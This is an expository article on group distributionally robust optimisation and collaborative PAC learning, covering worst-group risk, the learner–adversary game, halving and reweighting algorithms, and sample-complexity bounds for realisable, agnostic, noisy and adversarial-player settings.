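# Group distributionally robust optimisation and collaborative learning: training one model to do well on every subpopulation

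## What it means to do well on every group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and collaborative learning are two machine learning approaches to training a single model that has a low error on each of several named parts of its data, usually called *groups*. Ordinary training aims for a low average error, but a model can achieve that and still do badly on a small group. A group may be the patients of one hospital, the speakers of one language, or the photographs of birds against an unusual background.

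### From average error to worst-group error

A model here is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the kind of bird in it. Training selects one model from a class of candidates, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's parameters. The data come from a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and correct answer. A *loss* function scores a single prediction, and worse predictions get higher scores. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, often cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model's *risk* on a distribution is its expected loss there, so with the 0–1 loss the risk is the error rate.

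Nobody can minimise the risk directly, because the true distribution is unknown. The standard substitute is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the model with the smallest average loss over all the training examples.

Now let the data consist of $k$ groups, each a distribution of its own, and write $R_g(h)$ for the risk of model $h$ on group $g$. If group $g$ supplies a share $p_g$ of the data, the average risk is $\sum_g p_g R_g(h)$. The *worst-group error* is the largest of the $k$ error rates, whatever the shares. Suppose there are two groups and two candidate models:

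| Model | Error on group 1 (95% of the data) | Error on group 2 (5% of the data) | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 5.15% | 8% |

Given enough data to measure these rates, ERM selects A, because A's three-point advantage on the large group lowers average error by 2.85 points, while its 32-point disadvantage on the small group raises it by only 1.6. Ranking the models by worst-group error selects B. B is also the only model that meets a requirement of at most 10% error on both groups.

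A is a reasonable choice if the model will face the same 95–5 mix in use and an error is equally harmful in either group, because A makes fewer errors on that mix. The reason to prefer B is either fairness to the people in group 2 or doubt about the mix. Even a small doubt can matter, because B also has the lower average error once group 2 exceeds about 8.6% of the data.

The mix of groups in a training set often depends on how the data happened to be collected. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) make this point in *Agnostic Federated Learning* about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Whether a phone takes part may depend on whether it is charging or online, so the training data may not represent the model's eventual users.

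Real models also have such gaps. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network they trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The background was a *spurious correlation*, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in some groups.

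*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured how well language models predict Yelp reviews, using perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32, while one trained on 10% Yelp reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43.

### Two demands and one optimum

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, start from several hospitals with different patients that want to predict a disease and to deploy one common classifier. Each hospital needs the classifier to work on its own patients. So the collaborative demand is a threshold:

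$$R_g(h) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

Because the samples are random, the formal version requires this only with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of failure. The "PAC" in the title stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to the error tolerance. Blum and colleagues also study a personalised variant in which each participant may receive a different classifier. This is easier because no single model has to work for every group.

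Group DRO sets no threshold. It asks for the model whose largest group risk is as small as possible:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{g}\ R_g(h).$$

OPT is the smallest worst-group risk that any model in the class attains. A model's worst-group risk is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when its risk on every group is at most $\varepsilon$, so some model in the class meets the threshold on every group exactly when OPT is at most $\varepsilon$. If the class contains only A and B, OPT is 8%, so a 10% requirement is feasible but a 5% requirement is not, however much data anyone collects.

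Blum and colleagues avoid infeasible thresholds in their main results by assuming that some classifier in the class is perfect on every group. This is the *realisable* case. OPT is then zero, and every positive $\varepsilon$ is a sensible thing to ask for. Without the assumption, the *agnostic* case, the target has to move with what is possible:

$$\max_{g}\ R_g(h) \le \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon.$$

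Here $\varepsilon$ means the error allowed beyond the best attainable, whereas before it meant the total error allowed. In the example, $\varepsilon$ = 2% would permit a worst-group error of 10%. The general name for this problem is *multi-distribution learning*. Setting OPT to zero recovers the original threshold.

The equivalence holds when both demands range over the same candidate models. Group DRO, in its usual form, requires a single member of the original class, but the collaborative algorithms may return something outside it, such as a majority vote of several classifiers or a random choice among them. This can greatly reduce the worst-group error. If a class contains just two models, each perfect on one group and always wrong on the other, OPT is 100%, but tossing a coin between the models for each prediction gives an expected error of 50% on both groups.

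Mohri and colleagues prove that ERM can fall short of the best possible model by this measure even with unlimited data. In their example, two clients contribute equally and every input is the same. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled data contain three 1s for every 0, so ERM, which minimises average cross-entropy, predicts 1 with probability 3/4. Its loss on client 2 is about 0.84 (in natural logarithms). Predicting 1 with probability 1/2 lowers the worst loss to about 0.69, the minimum any model can achieve. The gap is $\log(2/\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.14.

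The same example also counts against the worst-group objective, because a maximum over groups does not distinguish a group the model serves badly from one that is merely hard. Client 2's labels are pure noise, so no model could achieve a loss below 0.69 there. Lowering client 2's loss by 0.14 means raising client 1's from 0.29 to 0.69, because the model has to predict 50/50 for a client whose label never varies.

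Oren and colleagues ran into this with language models, where plain log loss pushed training almost entirely towards difficult topics such as long news stories. To correct for this, they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the best loss possible on that topic. In the two-client example, subtracting the exact best loss would move the compromise from a probability of 1/2 to 4/5. Which group counts as worst therefore depends on what is measured.

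### All mixtures at once

*Distributionally robust optimisation*, the older field from which group DRO takes its name, starts from doubt about the test data. One writes down an *uncertainty set* of distributions that the model might face and minimises the risk under the worst of them. Sagawa and colleagues take as their set every mixture of the $k$ groups, in any proportions at all. That is an infinite set, but only $k$ of its members matter. The risk on a mixture with weights $q_1,\dots,q_k$, which are non-negative and sum to one, is

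$$\sum_{g} q_g R_g(h) \ \le\ \max_{g} R_g(h),$$

because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. Putting all the weight on the worst group turns the inequality into an equality. The worst mixture is therefore always as bad as the worst single group, and no worse.

A model's worst-group risk is therefore also a guarantee against *subpopulation shift*, a change in the groups' proportions between training and test. Whatever the future mix of the two groups in the table, model B's error will lie between 5% and 8%, and model A's between 2% and 40%. The guarantee assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same, so it doesn't cover changes within a group or a new group that isn't a mixture of the existing ones.

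Groups are needed because, in classification, letting the worst case range over reweightings of individual examples can leave the ranking of models unchanged. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows this for the set of all distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution, using a standard family of distance measures. With the 0–1 loss, the worst distribution in that set shifts weight from the examples the model gets right to those it gets wrong, and the resulting error depends only on how many it gets wrong. The robust criterion therefore ranks models by average error, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. It would prefer A to B because A makes fewer errors overall, even though those errors are concentrated in group 2.

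Groups restore the missing structure because reweighting a group changes the weights of its correctly and incorrectly classified examples together. Hu and colleagues let the user choose the groups, for example by dividing the data by class label or by when and where it was collected. The method therefore depends heavily on the user's knowledge of what is likely to change.

One can also limit how far the proportions may move. Hu and colleagues keep the group weights within a set distance of the training proportions, and Oren and colleagues cap the factor by which any topic's share may grow. If group 2 can at most double, to 10% of the data, the worst case is 5.8% for A and 5.3% for B, so B is still slightly better. Allowing every mixture is the most cautious choice, and the one for which the worst case reduces to a single group.

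### The objective as a game

Because the worst mixture and the worst group give the same value, the group DRO objective can also take this form:

$$\min_{h}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g R_g(h).$$

The min-max problem is a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. The learner picks a model to minimise the weighted risk, and the adversary picks the group weights $q$ to maximise it. They don't have to solve the game in one step. They can take turns, with the learner improving the model under the current weights and the adversary shifting weight towards the groups on which the current model performs badly.

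A standard rule for the adversary is *multiplicative weights*. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size $\eta$, then divide by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{j} q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}},$$

where $L_g$ is the current loss on group $g$. Take two groups with weights 0.5 and 0.5, losses 1.0 and 0.2, and a step size of 0.5. The first product is $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$ and the second is $0.5 \times e^{0.1} \approx 0.553$. Their sum is about 1.377, so the new weights are about 0.60 and 0.40. If the losses never changed, ten such steps would bring the first weight to about 0.98, close to the single worst group of the previous argument. In practice the learner is responding all the while: as the loss on the first group falls, its weight grows more slowly, and another group may overtake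 it.

When the loss is convex in the model's parameters (roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), weights fixed at the start could in principle replace the game. Sagawa and colleagues show that the robust model is then among the minimisers of some fixed weighted average of the group losses, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, suitable weights may not exist. They give an example with two data points in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any fixed weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

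### Where the two lines began

Blum and colleagues began the work on collaborative learning in 2017 by asking how many more samples it takes to satisfy $k$ groups than to satisfy one. Group DRO grew out of Hu and colleagues' work, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Oren and colleagues applied the idea to topics in text in 2019, and Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks later that year. These researchers studied how to train on a dataset they already had. In agnostic federated learning, also from 2019, Mohri and colleagues pose the same minimax problem with clients, or clusters of clients, as the groups.

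The lines of research also arrived at similar methods. Sagawa and colleagues update the group weights by an exponential rule of the kind above, and Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, had already applied such a rule to collaborative learning. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, then set out all three formulations as instances of one problem, an equivalence that, by their account, the field had not recognised before. Work in federated learning still treats the mixture as unknown. For example, *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) allows the clients' true shares to differ from their shares of the training data.

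## Collaborative learning when a perfect model exists

In the realisable case, some classifier in the class is perfect on every group. Blum and colleagues ask how many examples a learning algorithm needs to reach an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every group. They represent the groups as $k$ players. Player $i$ has a distribution $D_i$ over inputs, and a single unknown target function $f^*$ from the class correctly labels every player's inputs. The algorithm can request a fresh labelled example from any player, and can choose the next player based on the examples it already has. Its sample complexity is the total number of examples it requests.

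The cost of serving a single player depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A sample of

$$m_{\varepsilon,\delta} = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

examples is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any classifier in the class that fits all of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. (The $O$ hides a constant factor.) The *overhead* is the number of examples that serve all $k$ players divided by the number that serve one.

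The simplest approach takes $m_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ examples from each player and fits one classifier to all of them, for an overhead of $k$. Taking only $m_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ examples in total, evenly mixed, would guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only on average over the players. With 64 players and an average error of 1%, one player could have an error of 64%. Reducing the average to $\varepsilon/k$ would keep every player's error to at most $\varepsilon$, but would take about $k$ times as many examples.

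### Releasing half the players at a time

A low average can hide one badly served player, but it can't hide many. Blum and colleagues' first algorithm relies on this. It starts with all $k$ players active and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an active player at random and request one example, and do this $m_{\varepsilon/4,\delta'}$ times, where $\delta'$ is a small share of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. The result is a sample from the uniform mixture of the active players' distributions.
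2. Find a classifier in the class that fits the whole sample. With high probability its error on the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/4$.
3. Request a fresh test batch from each active player, of roughly $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{k}{\delta'}$ examples, and measure the classifier's error on it.
4. Give the classifier to every player on whose batch the error is at most $3\varepsilon/4$, and release those players.

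At least half the active players leave in each round. Suppose $n$ players are active and $b$ of them have a true error above $\varepsilon/2$. Since the mixture error is the average,

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathrm{err}_i\ \ge\ \frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

so $b \le n/2$. This is Markov's inequality, by which at most half of a set of non-negative numbers can exceed twice their average. The test batches are large enough that, with high probability, every player with an error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ passes and no player with an error above $\varepsilon$ does. Players in between may pass or fail, and neither outcome does any harm.

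With $k = 64$, at most 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 players remain after the first six rounds. The seventh round trains on the last player alone, so seven rounds are always enough. Every round uses the same number of training examples, however many players are active. If the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, a round with tolerance $\varepsilon/4$ needs four times as many as learning for one player with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Seven rounds then need 28 times the single-player sample, while the simple approach needs 64 times. The difference is much larger with 1,024 players, where 11 rounds need 44 times the single-player sample and the simple approach needs 1,024 times.

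The test batches come on top of this, but their size doesn't depend on $d$, because checking one fixed classifier is easier than selecting one from a rich class. The full bound is

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon}\left((d+k)\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+k\ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right)\right),$$

which is an overhead of $O(\ln k)$ when $k$ is at most of the order of $d$. With far more players than that, the tests dominate the cost.

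Only step 2 can be hard to compute. The algorithm performs it once per round, so if an efficient method exists for fitting a classifier to one player's data, the whole algorithm is efficient too. With 64 players, it fits at most seven classifiers, whereas training for each player separately requires fitting 64.

### One classifier for everyone

The algorithm so far solves only the easier, personalised problem. In the *centralised* problem, all players must receive the same classifier. Letting the seven classifiers vote can fail, because a player who leaves after the first round contributes nothing to the later training samples, so the six later classifiers may all be wrong for that player.

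Blum and colleagues therefore keep every player until the end. They count how many classifiers have failed on each player so far and group players with equal counts into classes. In each round, the algorithm draws a separate sample from each class's mixture and fits a single classifier to all the samples together. The constants are set so that, by Markov's inequality, this classifier fails on at most one-eighth of the players in each class, so players with many failures become rare. After $t = \lceil \tfrac{5}{2}\log_{8/7} k\rceil$ rounds, at least 60% of the $t$ classifiers have an error of at most $\varepsilon/6$ on any one player.

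The final output is the majority vote of all $t$ classifiers. For the vote to be wrong on an input, at least $0.5t$ classifiers must be wrong there. At most $0.4t$ classifiers are bad for a given player, so at least $0.1t$ of the wrong ones are good for that player, and they make up at least a sixth of the good classifiers. The good classifiers are wrong on at most $\varepsilon/6$ of the player's inputs on average, so at least a sixth of them can be wrong together on at most $6\times\varepsilon/6=\varepsilon$ of the inputs.

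There are about $\ln k$ rounds with up to about $\ln k$ samples in each, so the overhead is $O(\ln^2 k)$. A conference reviewer of the paper by Blum and colleagues pointed out that $t$ isn't small compared with $k$ unless there are a few hundred players. For 64 players, the formula gives 78 classifiers, more than one per player.

The vote usually lies outside the original class, and being allowed to leave the class matters. Blum and colleagues prove that if the guarantee must hold for every classifier in the class that fits the data, the overhead is of order $k$ again. In their example, each player has $d$ private inputs, each with probability $2\varepsilon/d$, and all players share one further input with the remaining probability. Every correct label is 0, and the class contains all classifiers that label at most $d$ private inputs as 1.

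If the sample contains fewer than half of some player's private inputs, the class includes a classifier that fits every example but labels that player's unseen inputs as 1, so its error on that player exceeds $\varepsilon$. To rule this out, the sample must contain at least $d/2$ private inputs from every player. Only a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the examples are private, so each player must supply about $d/(4\varepsilon)$ examples. The bound does not apply to the majority vote, because no single classifier in it has to be accurate for every player.

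### Removing a logarithm by reweighting

In *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018) attribute the second factor of $\ln k$ to drawing a separate sample for each class of players. They instead draw one sample per round from a weighted mixture of the players' distributions. Every player starts with weight 1, and the weight doubles whenever the current classifier fails that player's test. This is a form of multiplicative weights: the more often classifiers fail a player's test, the more of the next sample comes from that player.

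The proof compares one player's weight with the total. In each round the failing players hold at most one-eighth of the total weight, again by Markov's inequality, so doubling their weights multiplies the total by at most $9/8$. A player who has failed $e$ times has weight $2^e$, which can't exceed the total:

$$2^{e}\ \le\ k\left(\tfrac{9}{8}\right)^{t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e\ \le\ \log_2 k + 0.17\,t.$$

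With $t = 5\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ rounds, $e$ is below $0.4t$. For 64 players, there are 30 rounds and the final total weight is at most about 2,190. A player who failed 12 times would have a weight of 4,096, so no player can fail more than 11 times. At least 19 of the 30 classifiers are therefore good for each player, and the majority vote works as before.

Chen and colleagues reached the same $O(\ln k)$ overhead independently. The basic version of their algorithm still has an extra logarithm when $k$ is close to $d$, because it makes the tests long enough for all of them to be right in every round. Their refined version uses shorter tests, each with a 1% chance of a wrong verdict, and they prove that the weights still work despite occasional errors. Its sample bound is

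$$O\!\left(\frac{(\ln k+\ln\frac{1}{\delta})(d+k)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The constants are far from practical. The refined version runs for $2000\ln(k/\delta)$ rounds, which is over 14,000 for 64 players and $\delta = 0.05$. Chen and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants in the proof, but they tuned them for their experiments. The tuned algorithms needed fewer samples than Blum and colleagues' method on several real datasets.

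By these bounds, a single shared classifier needs at most a constant factor more samples than the personalised solution when $k$ is of the order of $d$. Blum and colleagues had already adapted a similar reweighting scheme from *boosting*, a family of methods that train successive classifiers to focus on past mistakes and then combine them, but they gave only an $O(\ln^2 k)$ bound for it.

### Why some overhead remains

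When $k$ is of the order of $d$, no algorithm can avoid the remaining logarithm. Blum and colleagues prove this using $k$ special inputs, one for each player, and one uninformative input that all players share. A coin toss decides the correct label of each special input. Player $i$ either never draws special input $i$ or draws it with probability $2\varepsilon$, and the algorithm isn't told which.

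If a player has produced only the uninformative input so far, the special input may have probability zero for that player, or it may not have come up yet. In the second case a guess at its label is wrong half the time, and a wrong guess gives an error of $2\varepsilon$. Cutting this risk to $\delta$ for one player takes about $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ examples. Success on all $k$ players requires a risk of about $\delta/k$ for each, or about $\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$ examples in total. The class has VC dimension $k$, so for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ a single player would need only on the order of $k$ examples. The ratio of the total for $k$ players to the number for one is at least a constant times $\ln k$, written $\Omega(\ln k)$.

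Chen and colleagues state a more general lower bound of order $\max\{d\ln k,\ k\ln d\}/\varepsilon$ for any $k$ and $d$. However, *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (Deng and Qiao, 2024) describes a lower bound of order $d\ln k$ as an open problem, so it is safest to rely on the logarithmic lower bound only when $k$ and $d$ are of similar size.

All these reductions in sample size depend on choosing what to sample next. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, study how many examples an algorithm needs when it can make only $r$ rounds of requests. With a single round, where every request is fixed in advance, it needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon$ examples. Three rounds reduce this to roughly $(d\sqrt{k}+k)/\varepsilon$, and about $\log k$ rounds bring it within logarithmic factors of the optimum, $(d+k)/\varepsilon$.

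Their lower-bound construction helps explain why. Suppose that, ignoring constant factors, 55 of 64 players need $d/64$ examples each, eight need $d/8$, and one needs $d$, but nobody knows which is which. With three rounds, the algorithm can take $d/64$ from everyone, then $d/8$ from the nine players that need more, then $d$ from the last, for a total of about $3d$. With two rounds, it must skip one of these stages. It can take $d/8$ from everyone and then $d$ from the hardest player, for about $9d$, or take $d/64$ from everyone and then $d$ from each of the nine players that need more, for about $10d$. With one round, it must take $d$ from all 64 players, for a total of $64d$.

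### Malicious players and noisy labels

The guarantees assume that every player returns correct labels. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) allows up to a fraction $\eta$ of the players to return anything, and requires accurate classifiers only for the truthful players. In this setting, no algorithm can guarantee a single classifier that is accurate for all the truthful players, even with unlimited data and only one malicious player.

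To see this, suppose players 1 and 2 both draw only the input $x_1$, and everyone else draws only $x_0$. Player 1 always reports the label 1 for $x_1$, and player 2 always reports 0. The data are the same whichever of them is lying, so any single classifier fails the truthful one at least half the time. Personalised classifiers avoid the problem because each of the two players can receive one that agrees with their own reports.

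Qiao's algorithm keeps the halving scheme but replaces the fitting step. It takes samples from all active players and looks for a classifier in the class that perfectly fits the examples from at least 90% of those players. This classifier is accurate for a group of truthful players that makes up at least half of the active players. Once liars could make up more than a tenth of the active players, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each remaining player. The overhead is $O(\eta k+\ln k)$ when $k=O(d)$.

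No algorithm can avoid the $\eta k$ term. Suppose only one truthful player has informative data, and each of the $\eta k$ liars imitates that player with a made-up labelling. The algorithm can't distinguish these $\eta k+1$ players, so it has to learn a classifier for each.

Even a few possible liars make collaboration considerably less useful when the number of players is moderate. With up to four liars among 64 players, joint training is allowed only while at least 40 players are active. After one successful round, no more than 32 remain, and each may need a full budget of their own.

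The search is also slow. Among 64 players there are more than 83 million subsets that contain at least 90% of them, and the number grows exponentially with $k$. Qiao conjectures that no efficient algorithm can do much better than an overhead of $k$ once the number of liars grows as any positive power of $k$. The evidence is that groups of players with mutually consistent data can encode *cliques*, sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and finding a large clique is known to be hard. This counts against algorithms that look for consistent groups, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. If the number of liars stays below a fixed constant, trying all possible sets of liars takes only polynomial time.

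Unintentional label errors cause a different problem. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou note that Blum and colleagues' guarantee still holds, with a slightly modified algorithm, if the best classifier has an error of up to $\varepsilon/100$ on every player. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies larger amounts of random label noise, with $f^*$ still the best classifier for every player. The halving argument still works, but the tests need many more examples. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even $f^*$ has a measured error of 25%. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the test has to distinguish 25% from 26%, which takes on the order of 2,600 examples per player, compared with about 100 without noise.

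Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no better test or cleverer algorithm removes this cost. At a noise rate of one quarter, any method needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}+k\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

examples, even if each player may have a separate classifier. When $d$ is below $1/\varepsilon$, this is no better than learning for each player alone. Noise at a fixed rate below one half does much less damage with only one player, where the number of examples still grows as $1/\varepsilon$, so the additional cost comes from having to serve many.

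### Players who label the same input differently

Players may also disagree without anyone lying or making a mistake. For example, two users may want different replies to the same message, so no single classifier can be right for both. Deng and Qiao replace the one perfect classifier with a small number $s$ of good ones (they call this number $k$, which here is the number of players). Their condition, $(s,\varepsilon)$-*realisability*, holds if the class contains $s$ classifiers such that every player has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ under at least one of them. Nobody has to know in advance which classifier suits which player.

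The idea is to add the player's identity to the input. A combined classifier then consists of $s$ ordinary classifiers and a table that assigns each player to one of them. Under the condition, one such combination has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every player, so a version of Blum and colleagues' algorithm applies to this larger class. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number of examples is

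$$O\!\left(s\,d\,\log\frac{k}{s}+k\log k\right),$$

and each player receives a classifier with an error of at most $8\varepsilon$. A higher constant in the sample bound can bring the 8 down to any fixed number above 1. With $s = 1$ and a large $d$ the overhead is of order $\log k$, as before. As $s$ approaches $k$ the players' tasks become unrelated, and the overhead becomes linear in $k$.

Fitting the combined classifier can be much harder than fitting an ordinary one, because it also requires working out which players belong together. Deng and Qiao show that this step is *NP-hard* for $s \ge 3$ under mild conditions on the family of classes, and for some families already when $s = 2$. NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Trying every division of the players into $s$ sets takes exponential time.

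The problem is easier in two special cases. If all players draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in their labels, an algorithm that fits at most $s$ ordinary classifiers matches the general sample bound. The second case covers classes in which any dataset that no classifier fits contains two examples that no classifier fits together. The learner can then build a graph that connects two players whenever no classifier fits both of their datasets, and colour it so that connected players get different colours. Players of the same colour can share a classifier. For $s = 2$ this is efficient and needs no more data than the general method. For $s = 3$, finding a three-colouring is NP-hard, and the best efficient method that Deng and Qiao cite uses about $k^{0.2}$ colours, so the overhead grows as $k^{0.2}$ instead of $\log k$.

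## How much data the target costs when no model is perfect

In the agnostic case, even the best model makes mistakes, and the target is a worst-group risk of at most OPT + $\varepsilon$. The halving algorithm depends on a model with almost no average error, because then only a few groups can have high error. When the average error is well above zero, many groups can miss the target.

With 64 groups, OPT at 20% and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, every group needs an error of at most 25%. The best model for the uniform mixture has an average error of at most 20%, and fitting it to a finite sample might raise this to 21.25%. Ten groups could then have no errors while the other 54 had errors just above 25%, so the algorithm would release ten groups in that round instead of 32. If $\varepsilon$ were 1% and the sampling error were still a quarter of $\varepsilon$, it might release only three.

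Combining the classifiers by majority vote can also double the error. The vote is wrong only where at least half the classifiers are wrong, but if their average error is 20%, this can happen on up to 40% of the inputs. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou's agnostic algorithm has this factor of two in its guarantee, which is a worst-group risk of at most 2·OPT + $\varepsilon$. Its sample size for a finite class grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$, up to logarithmic factors.

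In the agnostic case, learning on a single distribution takes on the order of $(d+\ln\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is the baseline for judging how many more are needed for $k$ groups.

### Asking for examples where they are needed

For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ takes the place of the VC dimension, and one group needs about $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon^2$ examples. A learner that fixes all its sample sizes in advance has to allow for any group being the hard one, so it takes that many from each of the $k$ groups, or about $k\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Many of these examples are unnecessary if most groups are easy, or if several are so similar that a model that fits one also fits the rest. The learner can identify the hard groups only by training on some data and checking the errors.

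*Adaptive* or *on-demand* sampling lets the learner choose which group to sample next after seeing the earlier examples. This requires a source that can supply examples from a named group, such as a hospital that agrees to label more records. A learner that only receives a stream of mixed data can't choose the group, so it has to draw about 40,000 examples to collect 400 from a group that makes up 1% of the stream.

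Haghtalab and colleagues point out that researchers studying multi-group fairness usually work with such a stream, which can require up to $k$ times as many examples. The increase is easy to miss because these researchers count only the examples from the group in question when they state their guarantees.

### A game with two examples per round

For finite classes, Haghtalab and colleagues play out the game between learner and adversary instead of releasing groups. The adversary reweights the groups as before, but the learner keeps a probability for every model in the class and shifts probability away from models with high losses.

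Both players use *no-regret* methods. A player's regret is the gap between its total result and the total it would have got by repeating the single best choice in every round. A no-regret method makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero whatever the opponent does, and multiplicative weights is one example.

Let $p_t$ be the learner's distribution over models in round $t$, $q_t$ the adversary's distribution over groups, and $R_{q}(p)$ the expected risk when $q$ picks the group and $p$ picks the model. After $T$ rounds the algorithm returns $\bar p$, the average of $p_1,\dots,p_T$. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon/2$, then

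$$\max_g R_g(\bar p)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t} R_{q_t}(p_t)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\ \le\ \min_{h}\frac1T\sum_{t} R_{q_t}(h)+\varepsilon\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary has low regret, so always choosing the worst group would have gained it at most $\varepsilon/2$ more per round. The next follows in the same way from the learner's low regret. The last holds because some model has a risk of at most OPT on every group, and therefore on every mixture of groups. The argument does not require OPT to be small.

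The players can estimate a risk from a single random example. The estimate is very noisy but right on average, and the noise largely cancels over many rounds, so they never need accurate estimates. Earlier algorithms had the learner find a nearly optimal model in every round, which required an accurate estimate each time and multiplied the amount of data needed.

However, the two players need different amounts of data. The learner needs one example from the current mixture, drawn by picking a group according to $q_t$ and then sampling from that group, because every model in the class can be evaluated on the same example. The adversary compares groups, and a full comparison takes one example from each of the $k$ groups, so each round uses $k+1$ examples.

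Suppose the class has $2^{1000}$ models, with $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$. The game then takes about 280,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Each round uses 51 examples, so the total is about 14 million examples, which is no better than with fixed sample sizes.

Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary look at one group per round. It can use a method called Exp3, which picks a group according to $q_t$, measures the cost on one example, and divides the result by the probability of having picked that group. If the probability is 0.1 and the cost is 0.3, the estimate is 3 in a tenth of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.3. (The method adds a small constant to the probability to keep the estimates from becoming too large.)

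These estimates are noisier, so the adversary needs about $k$ times as many rounds as it would with a full comparison. But the number of rounds depends on the *sum* of what the two players need. In the example, the number of rounds rises to about 415,000, which takes about 830,000 examples at two per round.

The conference version of the paper saved the same amount of data by reusing examples. It drew one example from every group and let the adversary use that batch for $k$ rounds, so it also used an average of two examples per round. But the players' later choices depend on the batch, so losses on it may no longer be right on average. In a later version of the paper, Haghtalab and colleagues report that an earlier version had an error in its reduction between partial and full information, and that using Exp3 or a related method called ELP fixes it.

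### What each additional group costs

The resulting bound for finite classes is

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+k\ln(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The number of groups no longer multiplies the complexity of the class. With the numbers above and constants again ignored, each group adds about 2,800 examples, whereas learning it separately would take about 280,000.

Haghtalab and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, with $\ln(\min\{k,\ln|\mathcal{H}|\}/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(k/\delta)$. A simple case shows why each group needs so many examples. Each group has one input of its own, whose label is 1 with probability either $\frac12+2\varepsilon$ or $\frac12-2\varepsilon$. Predicting the less likely label or tossing a coin misses the target. Working out which label is more likely takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per group, and being right about all $k$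 groups at once adds the factor $\ln(k/\delta)$.

For finite classes, the upper bound doesn't need an extra factor of $\ln k$ multiplying the complexity of the class. This conflicted with a lower bound stated by Chen and colleagues, which included that factor. Haghtalab and colleagues traced the conflict to a small error in the proof of the lower bound, and Chen and colleagues confirmed the error.

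Learning can require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples per group even when one classifier is best for every group, as in Hanashiro and colleagues' lower bound for random label noise.

### Infinite classes and an open problem

Many useful classes, such as all straight-line boundaries between two kinds of points, contain infinitely many models. For these classes $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is infinite, and the learner can't keep a probability for each model. The VC dimension $d$ may still be finite, and then the known lower bound is of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

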